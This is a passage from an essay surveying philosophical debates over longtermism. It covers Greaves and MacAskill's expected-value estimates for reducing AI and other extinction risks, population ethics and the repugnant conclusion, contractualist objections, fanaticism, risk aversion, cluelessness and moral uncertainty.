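| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species lasts | 1 million years | $10^{10}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 1 million years | $10^{14}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| Solar system | 10 billion years | $10^{19}$ | $10^{27}$ |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion years | $10^{25}$ | $10^{36}$ |

The largest scenarios dominate any average. A 1-in-10,000 chance of filling the Milky Way adds $10^{32}$ lives to the average. Greaves and MacAskill use $10^{24}$ as their main estimate and think any reasonable figure would be higher. They also try two lower figures for sceptics. The first, $10^{18}$, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system and no chance of anything bigger. The second, $10^{14}$, assumes that people stay on Earth and never create digital minds.

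The second step is to answer the worry that the effects of our actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill look for states of the world that tend to last once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Another is a dictatorship that uses advanced AI to put down every rebellion and eventually hands power to an AI with the dictator's goals. If we can make a good lasting state more likely than a bad one, the effect won't fade.

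For the third step, they use malaria nets as a benchmark. At $4,000 per life saved, $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then estimate how much $100 could benefit the far future. In their AI example, they assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and they assume that $1 billion of careful spending would avert 1 per cent of that risk. The $1 billion therefore lowers the risk by $0.001 \times 0.01$, or one in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. If $10^{14}$ lives are at stake, each $100 saves 100 lives in expectation.

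| Use of $100 | Lives, if $10^{24}$ to come | If $10^{18}$ | If $10^{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the lowest population estimate, only the AI work beats nets, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their AI figures. Their estimate of the AI work's benefit could be nearly 4,000 times too high before nets did better, but nobody knows how to rule out an error of that size. They reply that society could also pay for research into what would work, or invest money until a good opportunity appears. A sceptic would have to show that none of these options is likely to help either to defeat their argument.

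They also say their argument depends on how neglected such work is, and they aren't sure it would hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, similarly distinguish what the usual arguments establish from what many longtermists believe. The arguments concern the next dollar spent on a few risks, and don't show that far-future effects should decide nearly every choice, or that they would still do so after large investments in reducing those risks.

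### Saving people and creating them

Even if donors should act on such tiny probabilities, these estimates equate saving a life with adding a new one. A net saves a child who already exists. Preventing extinction would save everyone alive at the time, but nearly all of the $10^{14}$ lives belong to people who would otherwise never exist. Greaves and MacAskill equate the two by assuming the total view, on which a population is better if it contains more total welfare, even if the increase comes from extra people. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism doesn't include that view, because his pairing test compares only worlds that contain the same people.

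Almost any decision about the distant future changes who will exist then. If even a drive to the supermarket can change who is born, a large policy will disturb so many lives that everyone alive two centuries later will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Suppose a country chooses cheap coal over clean energy, and in 2226 its ten million inhabitants have 40 units of welfare each. If it had chosen clean energy, ten million different people would have had 60 units each. Coal seems the worse choice, but it is hard to say whom it harmed, since the people with 40 units are glad to be alive and would never have existed under clean energy. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

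On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so the coal policy made nothing worse in 2226, which few people can accept. Parfit thought that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, we should ignore who they are and compare how well off they are. This principle is a natural extension of impartiality and implies that the coal policy made things worse, but it doesn't apply when the numbers differ.

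Many people are inclined to think that adding a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan was that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. John Broome showed that this neutrality is hard to state consistently. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child with 40 units of welfare, or the same child with 60. If both ways of having the child were as good as having none, they would be as good as each other, but a life with 60 units is better than one with 40. Neutrality must therefore mean that having the child and having none can't be ranked.

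That implies that adding a person, though supposedly neutral, can cancel out a real harm. Suppose the couple can give the child 60 units only by making their neighbour 5 units worse off. This is still better than having the child with 40 and leaving the neighbour alone. If it were worse than having no child, then having the child with 40 would also be worse than having no child, which neutrality denies. So it isn't worse than having no child, even though it harms the neighbour, the only person affected who exists either way.

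Most people also believe in an asymmetry between misery and happiness. They think it would be wrong to conceive a child certain to have a short life of terrible pain, but they don't think a couple wrongs the happy children it decides not to have. However, if misery counts against creating someone and happiness never counts in favour, extinction can seem better than survival. Suppose 1 per cent of $10^{14}$ future people would have lives not worth living. Those trillion miserable lives would count against humanity's survival, and no number of happy lives could outweigh them.

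Johann Frick defends the asymmetry by comparing welfare to promises. We have a reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Perhaps we likewise have reason to make sure that anyone who exists is happy, but no reason to create people so that they can be happy. The comparison explains the asymmetry, but it doesn't by itself explain why the trillion miserable lives shouldn't settle the matter, since an empty world would contain no broken promises.

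### The repugnant conclusion

The total view avoids these puzzles because it counts an extra person's welfare the same as anyone else's. But it implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with 100 units of welfare each have a trillion units between them. Two trillion people with 1 unit each have twice as much, so the total view ranks that population higher, even though every life in it is barely worth living.

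People who reject the total view can be led to much the same place:

| Population | Who is in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people with 100 units | 100 billion |
| B | The same billion with 101 units, and 99 billion others with 1 unit | 200 billion |
| C | The same 100 billion people, all with 3 units | 300 billion |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because the same people have more welfare on average and share it equally. It follows that C is better than A. With enough extra people, the lives in C can be as close to worthless as we like.

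Ranking populations by average welfare would block the first move, because the average falls from 100 in A to 2 in B. But this average view leads to a worse conclusion. Suppose there are 100 people with 50 units each. Adding one person whose suffering puts her welfare at −10 would lower the average to 49.4, while adding 100 people with 5 units each would lower it to 27.5. On the average view, it is therefore better to add the person who suffers.

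The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems which show that every theory of this kind has some such cost. One, from 2000, concerns theories that rank populations by their members' welfare, and it uses three modest conditions:

1. If two populations are equally large and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
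3. Adding a large enough number of very happy people and one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing is at least as good as adding equally many people whose lives are all barely worth living.

Arrhenius proved that any theory that meets all three conditions has at least one of three unwelcome implications. The first is the repugnant conclusion. The second is that adding people with miserable lives can be better than adding people with lives worth living. The third is that a population whose members are equally well off can be worse than an unequal one of the same size that has less total welfare.

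The repugnant conclusion is therefore a weaker objection to the total view than it first seems, because the view's rivals also have repugnant implications. In 2021 more than two dozen philosophers and economists, including Greaves and MacAskill, signed a paper arguing that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. But the theorem does not support the total view. It shows that every theory of population has a serious problem, which is a reason to be cautious about any grant whose value comes almost entirely from lives that would otherwise never begin.

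### Longtermism without the total view

Some of the work that longtermists recommend can be justified by its benefits to people alive today. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion of us. If $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion, it saves 0.0083 lives on average, or one life per $12,000, which is three times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. This estimate follows Greaves and MacAskill in assuming that the risk is 0.1 per cent and that $1 billion would remove one-hundredth of it. They chose 0.1 per cent to be very cautious, and they cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 per cent. If the risk were 5 per cent and $1 billion still removed one-hundredth of it, saving a life would cost about $240.

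This defence doesn't work for asteroid detection, because on their figures it would cost about $43 billion for each living person saved. Pandemic preparation would cost about $66 million per person saved, although that figure leaves out its benefits in outbreaks that don't threaten everyone.

Donors can also try to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway. As Thornley explains in *Summary*, a short account of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, person-affecting views weaken the case for preventing extinction more than the case for making a populous future go better. Suppose $10^{14}$ people will live whatever happens, and an AI-enforced dictatorship would give them 20 units of welfare each instead of 60. Preventing the dictatorship would be enormously valuable even if creating happy people has no value. A donor who accepts the asymmetry has another reason to prevent futures full of suffering.

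This doesn't help someone with a strict person-affecting view, since the dictatorship's subjects would be different people from those who would have lived in freedom. She would have to adopt something like Parfit's rule for equal numbers, which is a small concession and one she needs anyway to criticise the coal policy.

MacAskill has shifted his emphasis towards making the future better. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, some of it written with Fin Moorhouse, he compares increasing humanity's chance of survival with improving its future if it survives. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and its future would then be worth a tenth of the best it could achieve. The expected value is 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80 per cent.

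The argument works only if the future is likely to fall far short of the best. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, this could happen if the best future is a very narrow target and people fail to identify it, can't work towards it or don't want to. MacAskill's pessimism is somewhat plausible, because a rich and peaceful society can still make a huge moral mistake. Many prosperous societies kept slaves, and a future civilisation that treated people very well might farm trillions of suffering animals.

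MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view, since it is far from clear how anyone could make a better future more likely. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary condition from which society could find its own way to something close to the best future, rather than choosing an ideal and steering towards it.

This argument should appeal to people who reject the total view, because it concerns the quality of future lives as well as their number. But the claim that a decent future would be worth only a tenth of the best requires a scale for measuring whole futures. If the best future scores so highly mainly because it contains more people, the argument still depends on the total view.

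### The complaints of future people

Curran argues that contractualists should reject most longtermist projects even if future people have the same kinds of claims on us as people alive today. She sets aside the non-identity problem and assumes that our choices don't change the size of the population, so her argument doesn't depend on any view about creating people.

*Longtermism and aggregation* describes a philanthropist who can fund either treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or research into AI security. A hundred million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that chance, saving 50 lives on average. But it would improve each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment would make each patient almost certain to survive. A contractualist who compares people's prospects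 one at a time will help the patients.

Curran argues that defenders of limited aggregation can't add up the hundred million small risks. In Curran's example, Harry sees a child choking across a road. He should cross, despite a tiny risk of being hit by a car. Since he couldn't permissibly put his own claim first, it fails Voorhoeve's test. Tiny risks of death therefore don't count against near-certain death, however many people face them.

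Her most original argument concerns ex post contractualists, who can support malaria nets because they expect some children to die without them. But with a catastrophe, either everyone dies or no one does. Although the philanthropist's gift to AI research prevents 50 deaths in expectation, there is no possible outcome in which exactly 50 people die for lack of that research. To justify neglecting the patients, he can therefore point only to 100 million possible deaths, each of which his gift makes very slightly less likely.

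The same reasoning seems to rule out sensible precautions against natural disasters. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing a city of ten million. A government can either make the city safe or pay for treatment that will save one patient, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives on average, but her argument implies that the government should save Donald. She agrees that this is hard to accept.

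Her main reply is that governments can justify whole programmes instead of single projects. If a government protected 2,000 cities like this one, the chance of at least one volcano erupting would be about 63 per cent. With 10,000 cities it would be over 99 per cent, so the government could confidently expect to save at least one. She argues that longtermists can't use this reply because their projects change the probability of catastrophe so little that no practical number of them would make success likely. Eruptions are rare, but the defences work when one happens, whereas we have very little control over the far future.

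Curran acknowledges problems with this reply. On a strict one-by-one comparison, treating Donald would still win over a programme with a 70 per cent chance of saving a city, and a useless project could be justified by attaching it to a successful programme. The reply also makes the protection of one city depend on how many others are in danger. A country with one volcano would therefore have to treat Donald, while a country with 10,000 would have to protect every city, even though the people living under each volcano face the same risk. Her argument is therefore a problem for contractualists about catastrophes in general, and gives longtermists less reason to change their minds than it first seems to.

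But it does explain why many people think a dying patient has a stronger complaint than anyone whom a longtermist project might help. Contractualists also have a simpler reason to doubt that we must prevent extinction for the sake of future generations. If humanity died out, those generations would never exist, so we would owe them no justification. Contractualists can still object to extinction on behalf of everyone it killed.

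### Justice between generations

Rawls thought that present people owe something to future people as a matter of justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, he asked how much each generation would agree to save if its representatives didn't know which generation they belonged to. He concluded that each must save enough to help build and maintain just institutions. Once those are secure, no generation has to make its descendants richer. Arrow's calculation has no such stopping point. Rawls's principle also doesn't require any generation to make the population larger.

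A duty to preserve just institutions supports some longtermist work but not all of it. A dictatorship that lasted for a million years would be unjust to everyone who lived under it, even if, as the non-identity problem points out, many of them would never have existed without it. A child whose parents met as slaves on the same plantation owes her existence to slavery, but she still has a right to be free. People who never exist have no such right, so the duty gives us a reason to prevent permanent tyranny but not to fill the Milky Way with people.

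Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest in *Longtermist Political Philosophy* that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individual choices. Institutions can last for centuries, and a constitution shapes far more lives than a donation does. They also argue that justice, equality and freedom conflict with longtermism less than they first appear to.

In "Capitalism and the Very Long Term" (2025), Nikhil Venkatesh argues that longtermists' concern for long-term welfare supports making economies less capitalist, and perhaps replacing capitalism altogether. People who don't yet exist can't buy anything, so market prices don't reflect their interests, and investors discount future returns at rates that longtermists would consider far too high. Defenders of capitalism will point to two centuries of growth, but Venkatesh doubts how much of that growth capitalism caused,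 and whether it can continue.

In the same symposium, Richard Friedrich Runge derives a concern for the distant future from virtue ethics. On the kind of theory Foot developed in her later work, what makes a living thing good depends on how its species lives. A good deer runs fast, because that is how deer escape wolves. Runge adds that a species' way of life must allow it to survive, so the mute swan's way of life couldn't include each female laying only one egg. Humans live by reasoning, so he thinks good human reasoning must respond to threats to our survival, including threats to distant generations.

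Runge's argument gives people a reason to prevent extinction without adding up welfare or requiring them to maximise anything. But it relies on a disputed step from what keeps a species going to what makes one of its members good. For example, a woman who devotes her life to her patients and never thinks about the distant future doesn't seem to lack a virtue.

Rex Lee, the third contributor, argues that having children wrongs them, because life involves serious harms they never consented to. He concludes that earlier generations owe later ones compensation, much as Pogge thinks rich countries owe it to the poor. He thinks we owe more to the generations nearest us, because we are more responsible for their existence and benefit more from it. Lee considers helping the people who will exist more important than ensuring that anyone does, and on his view extinction would at least end the wrong.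 Parents who think their children's lives are well worth the hardships will reject his premise, but they can still agree that a generation that enriches itself by damaging the climate owes its children compensation.

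## Choosing when outcomes and moral theories are uncertain

Efforts to prevent extinction, or to leave later generations with just institutions, may fail. Effective altruists usually deal with this uncertainty by comparing expected values, weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

Suppose a foundation with one grant to make can pay for medicine that is certain to save 1,000 lives, or for research with a one-in-a-billion chance of averting an extinction that would prevent $10^{16}$ future lives. MacAskill and Pummer discuss a similar choice, and they estimate that $10^{16}$ people could live on Earth over the next billion years.

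| | Medicine | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 | $10^{-9}$ |
| Lives at stake | 1,000 | $10^{16}$ |
| Expected lives | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |

The research has 10,000 times the expected value of the medicine only if the foundation also counts people in the distant future as much as people today, adds all their lives together, and treats creating a life as equal to saving one. Without that last premise, the research could save only the 8.3 billion people now alive, or 8.3 lives on average, and the medicine would be far better. If the foundation accepts all of these premises and must also do the most good it can, it has to fund the research, although 1,000 people will then die and the research will almost certainly save nobody.

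MacAskill and Pummer leave open how to treat small probabilities, as they do other disputed questions about value, but the foundation needs some method before it can choose.

### Fanaticism

Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of any moderate one. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit is committed to it. Even if the research had one chance in $10^{100}$ of succeeding instead of one in a billion, it would still be the better grant if enough future lives were at stake.

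The common defence of expected value, that gains and losses average out over many bets, does not help here. If 1,000 foundations each backed a different project with these odds, they would give up a million lives in total, and the chance that even one project succeeded would be about one in a million.

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the conclusion even though it goes against his intuition. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets that will certainly prevent one death or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that might one day sustain infinitely many happy minds. Wilkinson thinks the research is better, however unlikely it is to work, because every way of avoiding that verdict has worse implications.

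Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain the difficulty with a story. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to swap that for one that gives 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of winning by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living another day.

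If he should make every swap, he is reckless, which is nearly the same as being fanatical. If he should refuse one of them, he is timid, because at that point no prize, however large, can make up for a tiny loss of probability. He could also deny that a series of improvements must end with something better than it started with, but few philosophers want to give up that principle.

### What it costs to be timid

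Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has strange results, even though it may seem the obvious choice. Suppose a raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. It is then changed so that 99 per cent of payouts save 10,000 people and the other 1 per cent save 999. This is surely an improvement. Now repeat the change, each time multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller number by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an enormous number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original raffle, although every change improved it.

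The most natural explanation of timidity is that value has a ceiling, so that extra lives add less and less once there are enough of them. The value of saving people today would then depend on how close the universe already is to the ceiling. A donor might have to find out how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, or in galaxies that nobody will ever reach, before she could decide between two charities. With a ceiling on total value, a prospect can also rank above another even though it is worse for some people and better for nobody, which Harsanyi's theorem rules out. If the donor applied the ceiling only to the good she does herself, she would no longer need to know about distant lives, but her thousandth rescue would matter less than her first, although the thousandth person has just as much to lose.

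Another approach, which goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, is to ignore any outcome whose probability is too small. What it recommends depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Suppose a donor ignores anything less likely than one in a million, and a machine is about to save one person chosen at random from ten million. Each possible rescue has a probability of one in ten million, so she ignores them all, although somebody is certain to live. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, but it is still timid and still has trouble with the raffle.

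Beckstead and Thomas argue that recklessness has problems too. Reckless people become obsessed with infinity, since they must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however slight, to any finite good. A reckless donor would therefore have to spend her money on whichever religion or branch of physics seems most likely to offer an infinite good, and consider malaria only to break ties.

Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of error as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. This is a fair reason to distrust the feeling that the foundation's gamble is absurd, but an equally good reason to distrust claims that the chance of success is one in a billion rather than one in a trillion. On most speculative projects, donors have only such claims to rely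 on.

But donors seldom face choices this extreme. If a $1 billion programme has a 1 per cent chance of preventing extinction, each $100 raises the probability of success by about one in a billion. Few people would call the programme fanatical, and it would be odd to approve of it but not of paying for it. Petra Kosonen has argued that ignoring tiny probabilities does not undermine longtermism. The worry about fanaticism therefore applies best to projects that would have only a tiny chance of success even if fully funded.

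### Risk aversion and extinction

People can also reject expected value because they dislike risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses Lara Buchak's theory, which permits people to give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In one of his examples, a birdwatcher can visit a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems sensible.

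Pettigrew then applies the theory to the survival of humanity. He assumes that the future could be long and wonderful, long and miserable, or something in between, and that the miserable future would be as bad as the wonderful one would be good. The wonderful future is 100 times as likely. A moderately risk-averse person, who would settle for 35 birds instead of the even chance of 100, might replace a probability $p$ of doing at least so well with $p^{1.5}$. The two extreme futures then have these weights:

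| Weight, out of 10 million | Wonderful future | Miserable future |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 | 1 |
| Moderate risk aversion | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Preventing extinction raises the probability of both futures in the same proportion. A donor who maximises expected value would therefore support it. On these numbers, however, a risk-averse donor would do better to fund a charity working to end humanity quietly and painlessly.

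Pettigrew thinks the result may apply even to people who like risk. He imagines a climber leading eight people roped together. Five would risk serious injury to reach the summit and three would not, and he thinks she should turn back. He suggests that when a choice could seriously harm other people, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He stays neutral on what to conclude, but recognises that many readers will take the result as a reason to reject the longtermist's other assumptions.

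The conclusion depends on how bad the miserable future would be. If it were only a quarter as bad as the wonderful one is good, the same risk-averse donor would want humanity to survive. And if she mainly fears the miserable future, she could try to make it less likely, for instance by opposing an AI-enforced dictatorship, without wanting humanity to go extinct.

"Risk aversion" can also mean a dislike of the chance that one's own money will achieve nothing. Many donors feel this strongly but don't worry much about the worst possible future. They have a reason to choose the medicine over the research, whereas someone who fears the worst future might spend everything on a project that will probably fail.

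### How large the prize is

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the total view for the sake of argument but disputes the estimates. Longtermists often value preventing extinction as if humanity would then survive until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. But humanity would still face extinction risk in every later century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, it would need to keep that risk below about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

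Thorstad works through a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk from engineered diseases and other biological threats by a hundredth. At the high end of the estimate, that risk is 2 per cent a century. The calculation uses a population of 10 billion.

| Assumption | Life-years added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| The future lasts a million years unless a biological catastrophe ends it | 2 trillion | $0.125 |
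| All risks together come to 20 per cent in every century | 5 billion | $50 |
| The programme also lowers the risk only in this century | 1 billion | $250 |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so the programme falls from 800 times as cost-effective as those charities to less than half as cost-effective. If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect to complete only about four more centuries, and preventing one threat mostly leaves people to die of another. A higher estimate of the risk therefore weakens the case for reducing it. With a total risk of 1 per cent a century, the last figure in the table would be $50 or less.

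He also thinks longtermists overestimate how many people there will be. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and one projection he cites implies that at most about 30 billion more people will be born. If so, the foundation's research would save about 30 future lives on average, compared with 1,000 for the medicine.

Longtermists can reply that the danger may be temporary. If humanity gets through the next century or two and then becomes very safe, perhaps by spreading to other planets, the future could still be enormous. Even a 1 per cent chance that preventing extinction secures all $10^{16}$ lives gives the research an expected value of 100,000 lives, again far more than the medicine. The arithmetic is correct, but the case for the research now depends on one small probability multiplied by another. Thorstad's corrections are therefore most persuasive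 to people who already have doubts about fanaticism.

### Cluelessness

All these calculations leave out most of what a grant will do. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Hitler. Any act that affects who is born has consequences for as long as there are people, as the Paralysis Argument also assumes. Lenman argued that consequentialists can foresee only a tiny part of an act's effects, and so are clueless about which acts are best.

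MacAskill and Pummer answer with the example of treating a child for intestinal worms. The treatment might lead, through a long series of accidents, to a genocidal dictator. But going to the cinema instead might do the same, and nobody has any reason to think either choice is more likely to do so. They call these effects "vast but also silent", and think a donor can ignore them.

Hilary Greaves accepts that remote effects cancel out in expectation in cases of what she calls simple cluelessness, where the evidence about them is the same on both sides. She thinks many decisions of interest to effective altruists instead involve complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect some good effects and some bad ones. Saving a child's life, for example, affects the size of the population, which could strain a country's schools or help its economy grow. Parents who expect their children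 to survive may have fewer of them. The child may grow up to eat many factory-farmed chickens. These effects don't cancel out just because a donor can't tell which are larger.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers a donor whose evidence is too thin to support exact probabilities. He represents her beliefs by a set of reasonable probability assignments and considers the maximality rule, which permits her to choose an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every assignment in the set. Suppose she is comparing malaria nets with Make-A-Wish, a charity that arranges treats for seriously ill children. On some reasonable assignments the long-run effects of the nets are good, but on others they are bad enough to make Make-A-Wish better. The rule then permits either gift, so she need not follow effective altruists' rankings of charities. Mogensen does not welcome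 this result, but he concludes that we lack a compelling theory of choice that supports those rankings while taking seriously both the long term and our uncertainty about it.

The obvious reply is to estimate the remote effects as well as one can and choose the option that comes out best. Greaves thought this might turn out to be right, while Mogensen called it naive. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, is more sympathetic to it. On his account, we feel clueless largely because our estimates are fragile, meaning that we expect them to change a great deal if we learn more. This fragility is a reason to do more research, but a donor who has to decide today can still use her current estimate.

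### Consequences nobody has thought of

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni thinks estimates can't solve the problem because people are unaware of most of the possibilities. A donor in 1900 who paid for research into artificial fertiliser could have imagined bigger harvests and perhaps cheaper explosives. She could hardly have considered sheds of 50,000 chickens fed on cheap grain, so she couldn't have given them a probability. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that we are in the same position with superintelligent machines or civilisations in space, and that people who care impartially about all consequences can't say which of two strategies is better.

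DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, puts the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that we would still prefer it if we could add up all the consequences of both.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason, and the acts are incomparable.
3. Our understanding of every pair of acts is that coarse.

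If this is right, impartial concern for total welfare gives nobody a reason to choose malaria nets over a yacht. DiGiovanni thinks we can still be guided by honesty and compassion, and so doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

Several critics say that the unknown effects should cancel out, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad overall. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing this doesn't make the good and bad effects equal. When we discover one new consequence, we learn something about what else we may have missed, and the supposed balance disappears. Other critics say that some acts are plainly better than others, so one of the premises must be false. He replies that nobody can simply see that an act has better consequences for the whole universe. That seems true, but the premises also imply that there is no impartial reason to pull a child out of a pond, and most people will be more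 confident that there is such a reason than that premise 1 is true.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the three judges, including DiGiovanni and Mogensen, gave prizes to three essays but withheld the largest prize, of up to $50,000, because no essay had changed their minds much.

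Elliott Thornley won first place with an argument that even people with very imprecise beliefs can rule some options out. Suppose a donor can't decide between two sets of probabilities:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Grant A | 10 | 0 |
| Grant B | 0 | 10 |
| Grant C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

Grant C is never the best of the three, and tossing a coin between the other two is better than C on both sets of probabilities, so she has a reason not to choose C. One judge, Jesse Clifton, liked the argument but thought it gave too little support to the remaining options. Being best on one reasonable set of probabilities is a weak reason to choose a grant that might be terrible on another.

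In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects that the maximality rule is too sensitive to outliers. If 999 assignments favour nets and one favours Make-A-Wish, the gifts are incomparable under the rule, just as they would be if the assignments were evenly divided. He suggests that one option can be better to a degree, depending on how wide the two ranges are and how far apart their middles are. This seems an improvement, though Clifton doubts that anyone can say where the ranges begin and end.

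The third prize-winning essay defended "bracketing", in which a donor sets aside the effects she is clueless about and acts on the rest. She asks how each person would fare. Malaria medicine clearly makes a child in Borno better off, but she can't say how it affects most people in the distant future. The judges pointed out that the medicine also makes particular future people better or worse off, and it isn't clear when she may set them aside. People who reject consequentialism also need an answer to cluelessness. One judge, quoted in *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition*, said that on any plausible moral view we should save two drowning children rather than one, other things being equal, and that defenders of the view have to explain why the remote effects don't undermine that comparison.

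Most people give to malaria charities to help children, not to affect the distant future, so bracketing fits their reason for giving. It is much less useful to longtermists, who can't set aside the distant future because it is their whole reason for acting.

### Uncertainty between moral theories

A donor who had settled every question about consequences could still be unsure whether animals matter as much as people, or whether creating happy people is good. One proposal is to treat moral theories as she treats outcomes. She gives each theory a credence, meaning a probability that it is true, and estimates each option's choiceworthiness, or how strong the reasons for it would be if that theory were true. She then chooses the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

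$$EC(a) = \sum_i p_i \times CW_i(a)$$

Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that only people's welfare matters and 20 per cent confident that hens' welfare matters equally. With invented numbers, her choice might look like this:

| | Only people matter (80%) | Hens matter equally (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria medicine | 60 | 60 | **60** |
| Cage-free campaign | 0 | 500 | **100** |

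She should pay for the campaign, although she thinks it probably does nothing worthwhile. People sensibly take precautions against house fires they think unlikely, and a moral mistake can be worse than a house fire.

But the table assumes that the two theories share a scale, with a child's life worth 60 in each. Someone who thinks that only people matter might hold that each person has a dignity ten times as important as anything in the other theory. The medicine would then score 600 in the first column, its expected choiceworthiness would rise to 492, and it would easily beat the campaign. Neither theory settles which scale is right, because each ranks options without providing a way to compare its own importance with a rival's.

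MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord suggest in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that when theories offer no common scale, we should rescale each theory's scores so that they all vary by the same amount. With only two options, this favours the one backed by more credence, so the donor would buy medicine. Rescaling prevents a theory from dominating the decision just because its scores are large numbers. But it also gives a theory on which little is at stake as much influence as one on which the choice matters enormously.

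### Drifting towards the total view

Greaves and Ord found a further problem in a 2017 paper on population ethics. Suppose a donor is 99.9 per cent confident that average welfare is what matters, and 0.1 per cent confident in the total view, on which the sum of welfare matters. She must choose between a small population of $n$ people with 100 units of welfare each and a population a thousand times as large with 1 unit each. On the average view, the small population is better by 99 units, whatever the value of $n$. On the total view, the large one is better by $900n$ units. Suppose also that one unit of average welfare counts as much as a million units of total welfare, which heavily favours the average view. If she maximises expected value across the two views, she must still choose the large population once $n$ exceeds about 110 million, although she is almost certain that the small one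 is better.

| People in the small population | Weighted case for the small population | Weighted case for the large one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99 million | 0.9 million |
| 10 billion | 99 million | 9 billion |

With a million people, she follows the theory she believes. With 10 billion, she has to choose the world in which life is barely worth living, although she is almost certain it is the worse one. Greaves and Ord show that the same thing happens at any fixed rate of exchange, because the stakes grow with the population on the total view but not on the average view. Theories that count only welfare above some minimum level also gain influence this way. So the distant future can matter enormously to someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness, even if she finds the total view hard to believe.

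This is another form of fanaticism, in which a tiny credence in a theory replaces a tiny chance of success. Beckstead and Thomas conclude more generally that if people apply expected utility to their uncertainty about value, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes them reckless. Suppose the foundation is 99 per cent sure that it should ignore one-in-a-billion chances, which would make the research worth nothing. If its remaining 1 per cent credence values the research at 10 million lives, the average is 100,000 lives, and the foundation still has to turn down the medicine. An absolute ban on killing creates the same difficulty with a possible loss instead of a possible gain. If breaking the ban is infinitely bad, anyone who gives it the slightest credence can never break it, whatever else she believes.

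Someone convinced by Wilkinson will find nothing wrong with this. Everyone else has a reason to stop treating moral theories like lottery tickets.

### Parliaments and divided budgets

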